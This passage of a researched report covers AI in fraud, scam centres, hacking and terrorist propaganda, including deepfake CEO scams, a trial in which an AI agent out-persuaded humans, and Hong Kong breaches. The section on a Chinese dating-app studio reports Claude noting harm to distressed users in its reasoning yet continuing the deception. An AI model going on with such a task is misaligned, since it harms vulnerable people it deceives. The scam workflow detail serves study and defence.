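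The fraudsters used AI to overcome the employee's doubts, but the rest of the fraud was familiar, in that a senior person demanded secrecy, a junior one obeyed, and accounts were ready to receive the money. US prosecutors describe a similar pattern in an indictment unsealed in November 2026, alleging that three men and their accomplices took about US$129 million by using AI to imitate company executives and lawyers. A fake chief executive would tell an employee about a confidential deal and refer them to a fake lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. According to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), the money went to accounts in countries including Spain, Greece, Singapore and China, and then into cryptocurrency. One of the accused allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994. The three men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested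 the allegations.

Some reports of deepfake losses need checking. Tan (2026), in *Stronger responses against cybercrime needed*, says that a finance director in Singapore lost over S$670,000 in March 2025 after a video call with deepfakes of two senior executives. But the web address of an earlier story she links to includes the word "nearly" in describing the loss, which suggests that somebody stopped or recovered the payment.

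### Stopping the scam before the payment

The simplest defence is to end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number already known to be theirs, as Hong Kong police advised after the WhatsApp fraud. This works however good the clone is, because Mrs Lau's real son will answer his own phone. If thieves control the father's WhatsApp account, they will receive any reply sent through WhatsApp, but an ordinary phone call should reach him.

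Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with headquarters, but only after the transfers. Checking before the first transfer would probably have saved the whole HK$200 million. The US indictment contains another hint that such checks work. One defendant allegedly kept a script headed "lawyer call", with wording meant to stop victims from discussing the deal with colleagues. A demand for secrecy remains a warning sign even when the AI is better, because the fraud fails if the victim talks to the right person. However, these are individual cases and don't show how many scams call-backs prevent.

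Families can also agree on a secret word, as experts quoted by TechRadar recommend. This is free, but it takes more preparation than calling back, and somebody has to remember the word and remember to ask for it while the caller is saying there has been an accident.

A bank can delay or refuse a payment even when the customer believes the scammer. It can see that the recipient is new, that the sum is unusual or that other customers have complained about the account. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the California study told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. In both Hong Kong frauds, the victim paid in instalments, so holding the first large transfer would have left time to call the father or headquarters.

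That is an argument for delays, not a measurement of their effect. A victim who believes the story may still confirm the payment when the bank asks. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat that is due that afternoon. The more payments a bank holds, the more legitimate ones it will delay, so it makes sense to limit holds to large payments to new recipients.

Banks should be wary of identifying customers by voice. Some compare a phone caller's voice with a stored recording, but Tang and Groh warn that a typical system of this kind would probably accept cloned voices, even some that a human listener would think belonged to someone else.

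Caller-ID controls work earlier in the scam. The number on a phone's screen comes from the network where the call began, and a fraudster can sometimes replace it with a bank's number. Phone companies can block calls from abroad that display a local number, or check that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. These controls should make it harder to pose as a bank or the police by phone. They would have made no difference to the WhatsApp fraud, where the messages came from the father's real account, or to the video conference at Arup.

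Email filters and training have similar limits. The researchers behind the Braunschweig test recommend including personalised emails in training, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work. They also advise organisations to assume that phishing will still compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage an intruder can do from one.

Companies can prevent one deceived person from sending a large sum by requiring a second employee, preferably someone who wasn't on the video call, to make a separate check before approving the transfer. The rule has to apply to senior staff as well. In a Singapore case from October 2026, a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after fraudsters posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026).

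## How AI is used in romance and investment scams

Romance scams that lead to a fake investment, usually called "pig butchering", take weeks or months. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) prefer "romance baiting" because "pig butchering" demeans the victims. Most of the scammers' work is typing friendly messages, so a chatbot could take over far more of it than of a scam that depends on one urgent phone call.

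### From the first message to the blocked withdrawal

A scam centre begins by contacting people in bulk. Workers send texts that seem meant for someone else, or approach people on dating sites and social media. If somebody replies, the worker asks about their job, family, daily routine and investing experience, and the team decides whether to continue. According to Gressel and colleagues, the team soon drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts.

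Building trust takes the longest. The worker writes every day, remembers the victim's troubles and makes up others to share. A survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, described playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men wouldn't ask much about the work, and it made the character seem too well off to need their money. If a victim wants a video call, the gang can use a stand-in or a brief deepfake.

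Once the target trusts the false friend, a senior operator takes over and suggests a small investment on a platform that the gang controls. Such platforms are cheap; one trafficking victim had heard that a copy, with its source code, cost little more than $200. The target's account soon shows a profit, and the gang often lets the target withdraw some real money. A larger payment then seems safe, and the operator presses for one before the supposed opportunity closes.

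The victim usually discovers the fraud when trying to withdraw a large sum. The platform demands a fee, freezes the account or reports an error, and the operator uses each obstacle to ask for another payment until the victim runs out of money or gives up. The fraudsters may return later. In the last stage of the psychologist Monica Whitty's model of romance scams, which *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses to sort messages, the same person is defrauded again.

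Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts and floor plans sketched by trafficking victims to work out who did these jobs in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Some 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, made contact with scam victims and built trust. They followed playbooks, and managers threatened those who missed their quotas. The other 40 or so ran the division, took the scam victims' money, laundered it and maintained the technology.

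The 87% comes from that one division, although the study's abstract applies it to scam labour in general. Other centres may be organised differently. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes some that operate from prisons, flats and small offices, where there may be no separate senior team to take over.

### What a conversation costs

Neal Jetton says that AI lowers the threshold for cybercrime, meaning that more people can commit it. In a long scam, AI may also change who is worth defrauding. A target is worth pursuing when the chance that they will pay, multiplied by the sum they would pay, is greater than the cost of the conversation. Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that a personal bond lets criminals extract more money from one person. But building that bond takes weeks of somebody's time, which makes the cost high.

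Suppose a conversation costs a gang $200, and AI cuts that to $20. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Target | p | v | p × v | Worth pursuing at $200? | Worth pursuing at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, with large savings | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Trusting, with modest savings | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | No | Yes |
| Doubtful, with modest savings | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 | No | Yes |
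| Very doubtful, with modest savings | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 | No | No |

The gang would already have pursued the lonely person with large savings, and its expected profit from that conversation rises only from $800 to $980. The two people in the middle of the table are affected more, because the gang used to leave them alone. For anybody with $5,000 to lose, the minimum chance of payment that makes a conversation worthwhile falls from 4% to 0.4%.

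A tenfold fall in k overstates the AI's effect, because typing is only part of the cost. The gang also needs false identities, working social media accounts, senior operators and somewhere to send the money. If typing accounts for $150 of the $200, making it ten times cheaper reduces the total only to $65. At that cost, the trusting person with modest savings is still worth pursuing, but not the doubtful one.

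### Why scammers used to drive people away

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in 2012 why so many fraudulent emails said they came from Nigeria, when everybody already associated Nigeria with such emails. *Why Nigeria?* (StatsChat, 2012) summarises his answer, which is that fraudsters spend the most effort on dealing with people who reply. Some of these people recognise the scam and leave without paying, after taking up the fraudster's time. An absurd story deters most of them from replying in the first place.

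According to Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, Herley predicted that a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but make less profit. In a second invented example, which shows how that can happen, each victim pays $5,000 and the gang has to hold a conversation with everybody who replies.

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Result at $200 a conversation | Result at $20 a conversation |
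|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 30 | $50,000 loss | $130,000 profit |
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $30,000 profit | $48,000 profit |

At $200 per conversation, the believable email loses money because 970 conversations lead nowhere. At $20, the gang can afford them and does much better with the believable email. If Herley was right about why scammers tell absurd stories, cheaper conversations should make those stories rarer, and fraudsters should spend more time on people who have doubts.

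Scam centres had already moved some way in this direction without AI. A text that seems to have gone to the wrong number is believable, and the centre screens people during the conversation instead. If AI made the typing cheaper, the centre could screen them later. It would still have to screen them as long as a few senior operators took the money, because those operators have time for only so many victims. A chatbot might befriend thousands of people and pass on the most promising dozen. Most of the others would lose no money, but they would have spent weeks confiding in a chatbot they took for a person.

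Cheap AI conversations can also help defenders. Researchers have begun to build AI decoys that pose as victims and try to get scammers to reveal details such as the accounts they use. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models how scammers look for signs of a decoy while defenders try to keep them talking. In the invented example, 9,000 decoys among the replies to the believable email would again leave the scammer with a $50,000 loss, even at $20 a conversation.

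*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes attacking k directly by making a scammer's AI system process more text, which raises the cost of running it. Either method would have to work against real gangs, which can change their software once they notice what is happening.

### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, as well as five victims of the scams. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers took notes but made no recordings, for the interviewees' safety.

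In late 2024, the researchers began asking insiders about AI. All 34 they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned instructions to reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because of fears of surveillance by the Chinese government. Workers used ChatGPT to polish rough replies, translate messages, or suggest what to write next based on the conversation so far. They then copied the answer into the chat with the victim.

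Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as greetings that AI varied for each recipient, or trials in which one worker used AI to handle several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage on its own. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model for the same work. They also said that gangs thought the final stage too important to leave to software, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

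This is unusually direct evidence, but the sample wasn't random. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they mostly heard from workers who had got out. All 34 used ChatGPT, but that may not hold for centres that no charity can reach. The remark about cost is at least a year old, and Gressel and colleagues expected AI to keep getting cheaper.

### A week of conversation with an AI

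The same team tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from one university's community, and used four in a pilot. Ten of the remaining 32 withdrew, mainly for lack of time or interest, leaving 22 people from 12 countries.

The volunteers thought they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days and spent at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in a supporting role. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Software delayed the AI's replies and added small typing mistakes to make it seem human.

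At the end of the week, the volunteers rated the AI as more trustworthy overall. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance in only about seven of every 1,000 such trials. The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher for reliability and on a scale of online trust, but those two differences could more easily be due to chance.

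On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, or roughly ten and four people in a group of 22.

The gap of six people is stronger evidence if the same people obeyed both partners. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time, by the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers. If none of them did, the figure is about 18%. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may have appealed to more people.

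The human partners were also weak competition for the AI. They were university staff with six hours of training who did the job as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, fear a violent manager. The AI was attentive all day, with no other work to interrupt it. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". A real scam worker on a 12-hour shift might compete better for a victim's attention, though one handling dozens of victims at once might not.

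The trial's limits could bias its result in either direction. The volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than many victims, so others might be easier to fool. But the study required them to keep talking, while a stranger who receives a wrong-number text can ignore it. Seven days is also short for a romance scam, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The 46% figure therefore doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

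When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this largely to hindsight. Some volunteers had suspected the AI during the week, usually because it knew so much, but then accepted its excuses. This suggests that the signs were there for someone who had been warned to look. The trial did not test whether a warning would work on someone who had already grown fond of the AI.

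The team also ran three popular content filters on 250 made-up conversations that imitated the first two stages of the scam. The filters caught none of them for the right reason. They detect abuse, threats or explicit fraud, and a message asking how somebody's mother is recovering from surgery contains none of these. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that monitors a conversation over weeks for signs such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments.

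As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the trial with human volunteers. Two newer studies used AI models on both sides of the conversation. In a sample dialogue from *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), Grok 4 took seven turns to persuade a Llama model to agree to a test deposit. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had models run a fraudulent sale on a simulated marketplace. Such tests can show whether a model will run a scam and can keep its story consistent. But a model playing the victim has no savings or loneliness, so its agreement is poor evidence of what a person would do.

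The 2025 trial is therefore relied on more heavily than a sample of 22 volunteers justifies. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), for instance, cites it as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust over time. A safer conclusion is that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week and did at least as well as amateurs. Newer models are probably better at it.

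### What AI developers found on their own services

Several AI companies publish cases in which they closed criminals' accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scammers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. Its examples in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include a Cambodian scam network that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used AI for script writing, impersonation, translation and conversation with victims. These uses closely match what the insiders told Gressel's team.

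That year, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a different arrangement in a case study of a romance scam bot that other scammers could use to write their messages (Anthropic, 2025). The bot ran on the messaging app Telegram and had more than 10,000 monthly users, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. It helped people with poor English write warm, flattering messages to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Not every user was necessarily a scammer, but a service like this lowers the threshold in Jetton's sense.

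Soon afterwards, OpenAI found a partly automated scam, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the scam unusual because staff typed some requests into ChatGPT while an automated chatbot handled other conversations.

The fullest account of a scam centre is OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published in July 2026. After a tip from WhatsApp, the company closed a network of accounts that was probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. The users created dating profiles, invented investment experts, translated conversations, and made images of forged passports, legal notices and share certificates. They combined several kinds of fraud, for example by using a false romance to lead a victim to invest in cryptocurrency or gold.

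They also used ChatGPT to run the workplace, keeping records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions and translating discussions of visa problems. Escape attempts and apparent detention came up in some conversations. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom had reportedly lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses.

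By far the largest operation in these reports was run by a Chinese studio rather than a typical scam centre. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as real people, although about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person.

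The studio made its money by charging users, mainly Americans, for messages and matches. Each payment was presumably much smaller than what a typical investment fraud brings in. This fits the cost model, since a conversation that costs almost nothing to run is profitable even if it earns only a few dollars. The studio still hired real people to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which made the app seem genuine. When these workers chatted with users, another AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

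In most of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude had no way to tell that anyone was being charged under false pretences, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. In a small number, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Some of the users in those conversations had told it about a serious illness or acute distress.

Developers' reports miss gangs that run open-weight models. Anthropic also says it picks notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The reports are good evidence that criminals have used AI in these ways, but not of how common each use is.

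### Whether AI replaces the workers

AI does not seem to be replacing trafficked workers on a large scale, since gangs appear to be recruiting more of them. In July 2026, the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centres, and The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) puts the workforce in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at up to 300,000. Many have been detained, beaten and forced to commit fraud, according to UN Geneva's (2026) summary of a UN human rights report.

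Gangs also still pay for workers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found that recruiters' fees ranged from $500 to $7,000 per person, according to Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026). It also reported that authorities detected 13% more adult male trafficking victims in 2024 than in 2022, and linked the longer-term trend partly to forced scamming. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but the number didn't fall as ChatGPT spread through scam centres in those years.

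Recruiters also continue to look for speakers of languages that AI translates well. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports, from another UNODC study, that job advertisements connected with the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian. A chatbot can write to a target in good Norwegian, but a gang that wants to telephone the target, or appear on video without a deepfake, may still prefer a Norwegian speaker.

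The Poipet case is the clearest single example of a scam network using AI while still hiring people to chat. The network used ChatGPT to write to victims and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, which promised flights, meals and a work permit.

AI may still have affected the number of workers. The industry seems to have grown quickly. UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. UNODC's estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, but that also covers Australia and New Zealand, so the two can't be compared directly. In a growing industry, a gang can give every worker a chatbot and still want more workers, because each one now brings in more money. But it might have recruited even more without AI. The figures make large-scale replacement by 2026 unlikely, but they don't show how many workers there would have been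 without AI.

For now, AI seems mainly to make each worker more productive. It may start to replace workers if it becomes cheaper than forced labour or if police close more compounds, and Gressel and colleagues expect both. Software doesn't require dormitories or guards, and police can't find it by raiding a building. The Chinese dating apps, where AI did most of the talking and freelancers took the video calls, may be an early version of a scam business run mostly by software. UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, notes that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals, so a working system could spread well beyond the gang that built it.

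Forced scamming was already under way when generative AI was only starting to reach the public in 2022, the year INTERPOL issued its first alert about recruitment into scam centres. By March 2025 it had recorded victims from at least 66 countries, and traffickers had taken 74% of the victims to Southeast Asia, according to The Star's *AI-driven human trafficking scams from South-East Asia spreading globally* (2025). West Africa was emerging as a possible new centre.

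### The 2025 resolution on scam centres

South Korea proposed the Marrakech resolution on scam centres. INTERPOL lists it in English as "Joint Response to Eradicate Transnational Scam Centres". The vote was 125 to none, with one abstention, according to the Spanish text, *Respuesta conjunta para erradicar los centros de estafa transnacionales* (INTERPOL, 2025).

The resolution makes nine requests of member countries. Three are about information, and would have police quickly share what they know about a scam centre's location, methods, leaders and victims, exchange technical analysis of new criminal tools, and enter data from scam reports into Interpol's information system. On joint operations, members should plan regular raids and investigations together, especially in Southeast Asia, trace and recover the money, and send joint teams to countries where the gangs are based.

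The resolution hardly mentions AI. It gives deepfakes and fake investment apps as examples of new tools and recommends regular technical workshops on them. It does not mention chatbots, though insiders had been describing their daily use for about a year. Most of its other requests would apply equally to scam centres where workers write all the messages themselves.

The requests are more concrete than those in the press summaries of the 2026 AI resolution. An auditor could check, for example, whether a country had entered its scam reports in Interpol's system. But the text includes no deadlines or request for members to report on their progress.

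The resolution gives more attention to the workers. A person whom police find working in a scam compound may have defrauded dozens of people and may also have been kidnapped. The resolution asks for emergency procedures to rescue people held by force, permanent lines of communication between countries for that purpose, and agreements to send offenders and victims home. It also asks for psychological and financial support for victims, and for campaigns that warn job seekers about false offers of work abroad. Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity for people whom gangs forced to commit fraud, which the resolution doesn't promise.

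## How AI speeds up hacking

Unlike scammers, hackers don't always need to deceive someone, because they can enter a computer system through a flaw in its software. Neal Jetton warned that AI leaves defenders little time to fix such flaws. Adam doesn't name the recent attacks Jetton was discussing, but they were almost certainly the series of break-ins that Hong Kong companies and public bodies had disclosed in the previous few weeks.

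### The attacks in Hong Kong

The largest known breach was at URBTIX, the ticketing system for the Hong Kong government's performance venues. The contractor that owns and runs it reported an intrusion on 24 November 2026, according to the official notice, *城市售票網遭黑客入侵* (Information Services Department, 2026). Two days later, the contractor for SmartPLAY, the government's system for booking sports facilities, reported another (*康體通遭黑客非法進入*, Information Services Department, 2026). Most of the other cases in this table come from ChinaTechNews.

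| Victim | Date in November 2026 | Data affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gleneagles Hospital | Detected on the 18th, reported on the 23rd | Possibly patients' names, identity and passport numbers, and medical information; number of patients unknown |
| URBTIX | Reported on the 24th | Names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 1.3 million users |
| SmartPLAY | Reported on the 26th | About 90,000 accounts from an older booking system |
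| OneDegree, an online insurer | Disclosed during the month | About 110,000 people |
| Zurich Insurance Hong Kong | Disclosed during the month | 38,453 people |
| Octopus, the transit and payment card company | Disclosed by the 28th | At first, about 7,500 customers and 22,000 merchants |

Early figures like these can be far too low. Octopus first counted about 30,000 customers and merchants (Eswar, 2026, *Hong Kong's Octopus Payment System Hit by Cyberattack*). By 3 December, the day Jetton spoke, the company was saying that the attack had exposed about 600,000 payee records and copies of identity documents from some 700 applicants (Cerrudo, 2026, *Octopus Breach Exposes About 600,000 Payee Records*). One person may appear in several payee records, so the number of people affected could be smaller.

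By 27 November, unwire.hk's *2026 香港資料外洩時間線* (2026) had listed 27 publicised Hong Kong data breaches for the year, 18 of them from November.

The privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, said at a government press conference on 30 November that her office had received 339 reports of data breaches by the previous day, up from 225 in the same period of 2025. Of the 339, 165 involved hacking (Information Services Department, 2026, *為中小企提供免費AI保安掃描*).

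| Type of report | January–September 2026 | 1 October–29 November 2026 | Monthly average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 88 | 77 | 10, then 39 |
| All other breaches | 129 | 45 | 14, then 23 |

Some of this increase may have come from organisations becoming more willing to report breaches. The law does not yet require them to tell the commissioner, and news of one attack can prompt other organisations to come forward. That might explain why reports of other breaches, such as lost documents, also rose by about 60%. But hacking reports roughly quadrupled. More willingness to report probably can't account for a difference that large, so the number of successful attacks very likely rose too.

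Police figures also show a sudden rise in attacks using ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police recorded 40 cases in the first nine months of the year, or between four and five a month, and then 14 in little more than a month in the autumn.

### Whether the hackers used AI

The count of 30 attacks by hackers using AI comes from ChinaTechNews's report of a police briefing on 27 November. *黑客借AI批量窃取资料，香港一个月录30宗网络安全事故、政府售票网逾130万用户资料疑泄露* (杨, 2026), a report of the same briefing by the mainland outlet Cover News, is less specific. It says the police counted 30 incidents and said that criminals were using AI automation to steal customer data in bulk within a very short time, which doesn't mean the police had found AI in all 30.

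Other officials also spoke of AI in general terms. Sun Dong, Hong Kong's secretary for innovation, technology and industry, said on 30 November that hackers were using AI around the clock to scan for flaws and exploit them in bulk. He didn't link any particular break-in to a specific AI tool. The official notices on URBTIX and SmartPLAY don't mention AI.

The speed of a theft is weak evidence that hackers used AI. Once they have found a way to request one customer's record, an ordinary program can request a million more, and criminals were writing such programs long before chatbots existed. Investigators would have stronger evidence if they found an AI tool on a suspect's computer, recognised traces that a known AI tool leaves, or obtained records from the company whose model the hackers had used. The police had made no arrests in the Gleneagles case by late November.

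Better evidence comes from outside Hong Kong. In October 2026, Microsoft said that a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX, an AI-powered penetration-testing tool, to automate attacks on organisations worldwide, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). By naming the group and the tool, Microsoft was much more specific than Hong Kong officials have been in anything they have published about the local attacks.

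ARTEX is open source, so anyone can obtain and alter it. *AI黑客工具ARTEX引發網絡攻擊工業化警示* (陳, 2026) reported that the FBI has warned that criminals are using it for automated attacks. Jetton described this kind of misuse.

South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung said in early October that there were signs that AI had been used in breaches at commercial banks, and the authorities were investigating, according to IBTimes UK's *South Korea President Warns 'Signs Have Emerged of AI Being Used'* (2026). The investigation may not confirm that AI was used.

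Together, these cases make it likely that hackers used AI in at least some of the Hong Kong attacks. It is unknown how many would have failed without AI.

### The race to install a fix

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read or change data. A security researcher who finds such a flaw normally tells the program's maker privately. The maker then writes a fix, tests it and publishes it as an update.

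The update also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the change to work out what was wrong with it. They then look for organisations that still run the old version. Each organisation remains at risk until it installs the update, so its technicians are in a race with the attackers from the day the fix comes out.

If attackers find a software flaw before the maker does, they can use it while no fix exists. Security specialists call this a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to prepare.

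AI can shorten the work of both attackers and defenders, but not equally. A hospital, for example, might wait 14 days to install a security update because its technicians have to check that the appointment system and the scanners will still work. The figures below are invented and count from the day the maker publishes the update.

| Who uses AI | Attackers are ready | Hospital installs the fix | Days at risk |
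|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 10 | Day 14 | 4 |
| Attackers only | Day 1 | Day 14 | 13 |
| Attackers and hospital | Day 1 | Day 7 | 6 |

In this example, the hospital is at risk for longer than before anyone used AI, even though it halves its delay. Much of an attacker's preparation is reading code and trying things out, which AI can do quickly. The attacker also doesn't care if an attempt fails or crashes somebody's computer, but the hospital does, and it may have to wait for a quiet night to restart a system that its doctors use all day.

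AI can speed up attackers' search for unknown flaws, their analysis of published fixes and their hunt for organisations that haven't installed them. Automating that hunt also affects who gets attacked. A person choosing targets by hand would probably ignore a small charity, but a program that scans thousands of addresses will find it. Similarly, poorer victims become worth pursuing in romance scams when each conversation takes less work.

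Defenders can use AI to check software before releasing it, draft and test fixes, list the computers that need an update, and watch for intruders. AI helps much less when the delay comes from people waiting for one another. For instance, the department that oversees URBTIX could not simply have repaired the system itself, because a contractor had developed and owned it.

AI can now shorten the search for a software flaw to hours. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model took three hours to find a severe design flaw in Java, a programming language that many businesses' software depends on, according to 黃 (2026), in *AI三小時發現Java致命漏洞*. They called the flaw Java4Shell. The security company Calif described the discovery, and American cyber authorities issued an urgent alert.

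The three hours cover only the discovery. Companies then had to find out which of their programs contained the flaw and what they could safely change, and a large company may have hundreds of programs to check. If criminals with an equally capable model had found the flaw first, they could have kept it secret and started using it the same day.

It isn't clear from public accounts whether a fix was available before the Hong Kong break-ins or how long the victims had to install it. The cases therefore don't yet show whether attackers got in before the victims could have installed a fix, or how much time defenders have lost. Jetton's remark plausibly describes where hacking is going, and the Java case supports the part about finding flaws quickly.

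### AI scans for defenders

In response, the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office is arranging AI security scans, from December, of high-risk government systems that can be reached from the internet and handle personal data. Small and medium-sized companies and non-governmental organisations have been able to apply for free scans since 1 December. The government expects to help about 3,000 organisations in three months.

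The scans cost HK$1,200 (about US$150) each, or HK$600,000 for about 500, according to arthur (2026), in *港府免費 AI 保安掃描今起接受申請 傳採用綠盟 AI-PTS 公司資料會否進入 LLM？*. A small company that could never have afforded a specialist can now learn about some of its weak points for free, so in this respect AI makes defence easier as well as crime.

Each organisation gets only one free scan, though, so if a shop changes its website in February, a scan from December won't reveal a flaw in the new version. The scan also doesn't repair anything, and a shop with no technical staff may have nobody to fix the faults it finds.

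The results are sensitive too, since a list of a company's weak points would be useful to a thief. In an article headline, arthur asks whether company data will end up in a language model and mentions a rumour that the scans use a product from NSFOCUS, a Chinese security firm. Companies would reasonably want to know where the scanning service sends their data and how long it keeps the results.

### Would updates and multifactor authentication have helped?

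The police's breakdown of the 30 incidents is a rough test of Jetton's advice on updates and multifactor authentication. Eleven involved flaws in an application programming interface (API), which one program uses to request data from another, as when a phone app fetches a customer's bookings.

| Type of incident | Number | Prompt updates | Multifactor authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 14 | Help if the hackers used a flaw that already had a fix | Helps if they used a stolen password |
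| API flaw | 11 | Help if the flaw was in a product whose maker had published a fix | Helps little if the faulty channel is open to people who haven't logged in |
| Phishing | 5 | Help little if a victim simply gives away a password | Often stops a thief who has only the password |

The advice fits the five phishing incidents best, at least if the thieves were after passwords. It may also have mattered in many of the ransomware cases, but "ransomware" describes what hackers did after they got in, and the police figures don't show how they got in. The API flaws are the hardest to judge. If a contractor writes a system for a single client, there may be no published update to install, and the contractor has to find the mistake itself.

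The SmartPLAY breach called for a different precaution, deleting old data. SmartPLAY replaced an older booking system, Leisure Link, in 2023 and kept the old accounts so that returning users could fill in their details automatically. Hackers used this function to reach birth dates, addresses and phone numbers from about 90,000 accounts, and the names of about 1,500 users. The department has since removed the function and promised to delete the old data. Deleting it earlier would have affected few users, because most had already moved to SmartPLAY, and would have left the hackers much less to take.

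Multifactor authentication usually can't protect credentials that a program uses to log in by itself, because nobody is there to enter a code. In the Microsoft case, Storm-0940 abused stolen credentials belonging to a cloud backup application, according to IBTimes UK. Organisations have to protect such credentials in other ways, for example by limiting what each program can reach.

Even so, multifactor authentication may hold up better than installing updates promptly as AI improves. An update protects an organisation only if it is installed before attackers exploit the flaw, and AI is shortening the time they need to do that. A second proof of identity works against a stolen password however quickly the thief got it. Deleting old records and limiting how many a single user can download also help regardless of how fast attackers work.

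Some of these measures may become law in Hong Kong. The government and the privacy commissioner propose to make organisations set limits on how long they keep personal data, to regulate contractors directly and to fine those that break the rules. Organisations would also have to report breaches within a fixed time, which would make the commissioner's figures a better guide to how much hacking there is. Her office is due to consult legislators on 21 December.

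## How terrorist groups use AI

Interpol's counter-terrorism director, María del Carmen Muñoz González, says that terrorists use AI to make propaganda, and there is good evidence for this. Adam also attributes to her the claim that they use it to target audiences online, for which there is much less evidence. Her reported remarks do not cover attack planning, the subject of the most striking new evidence of 2026.

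### Making and translating propaganda

AI can now do a passable job of writing, translating, editing and presenting propaganda videos in several languages, work that would otherwise take a team. Police also can't identify and arrest a synthetic presenter. Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Islamic State branch centred on Afghanistan, made deepfake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May, a synthetic newsreader presented the group's report. The branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023.

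The far right uses similar tools. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that several Telegram channels posted racist songs made with Suno, a commercial music generator. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) describes Telegram users who share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Many of them are "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary law doesn't apply to them.

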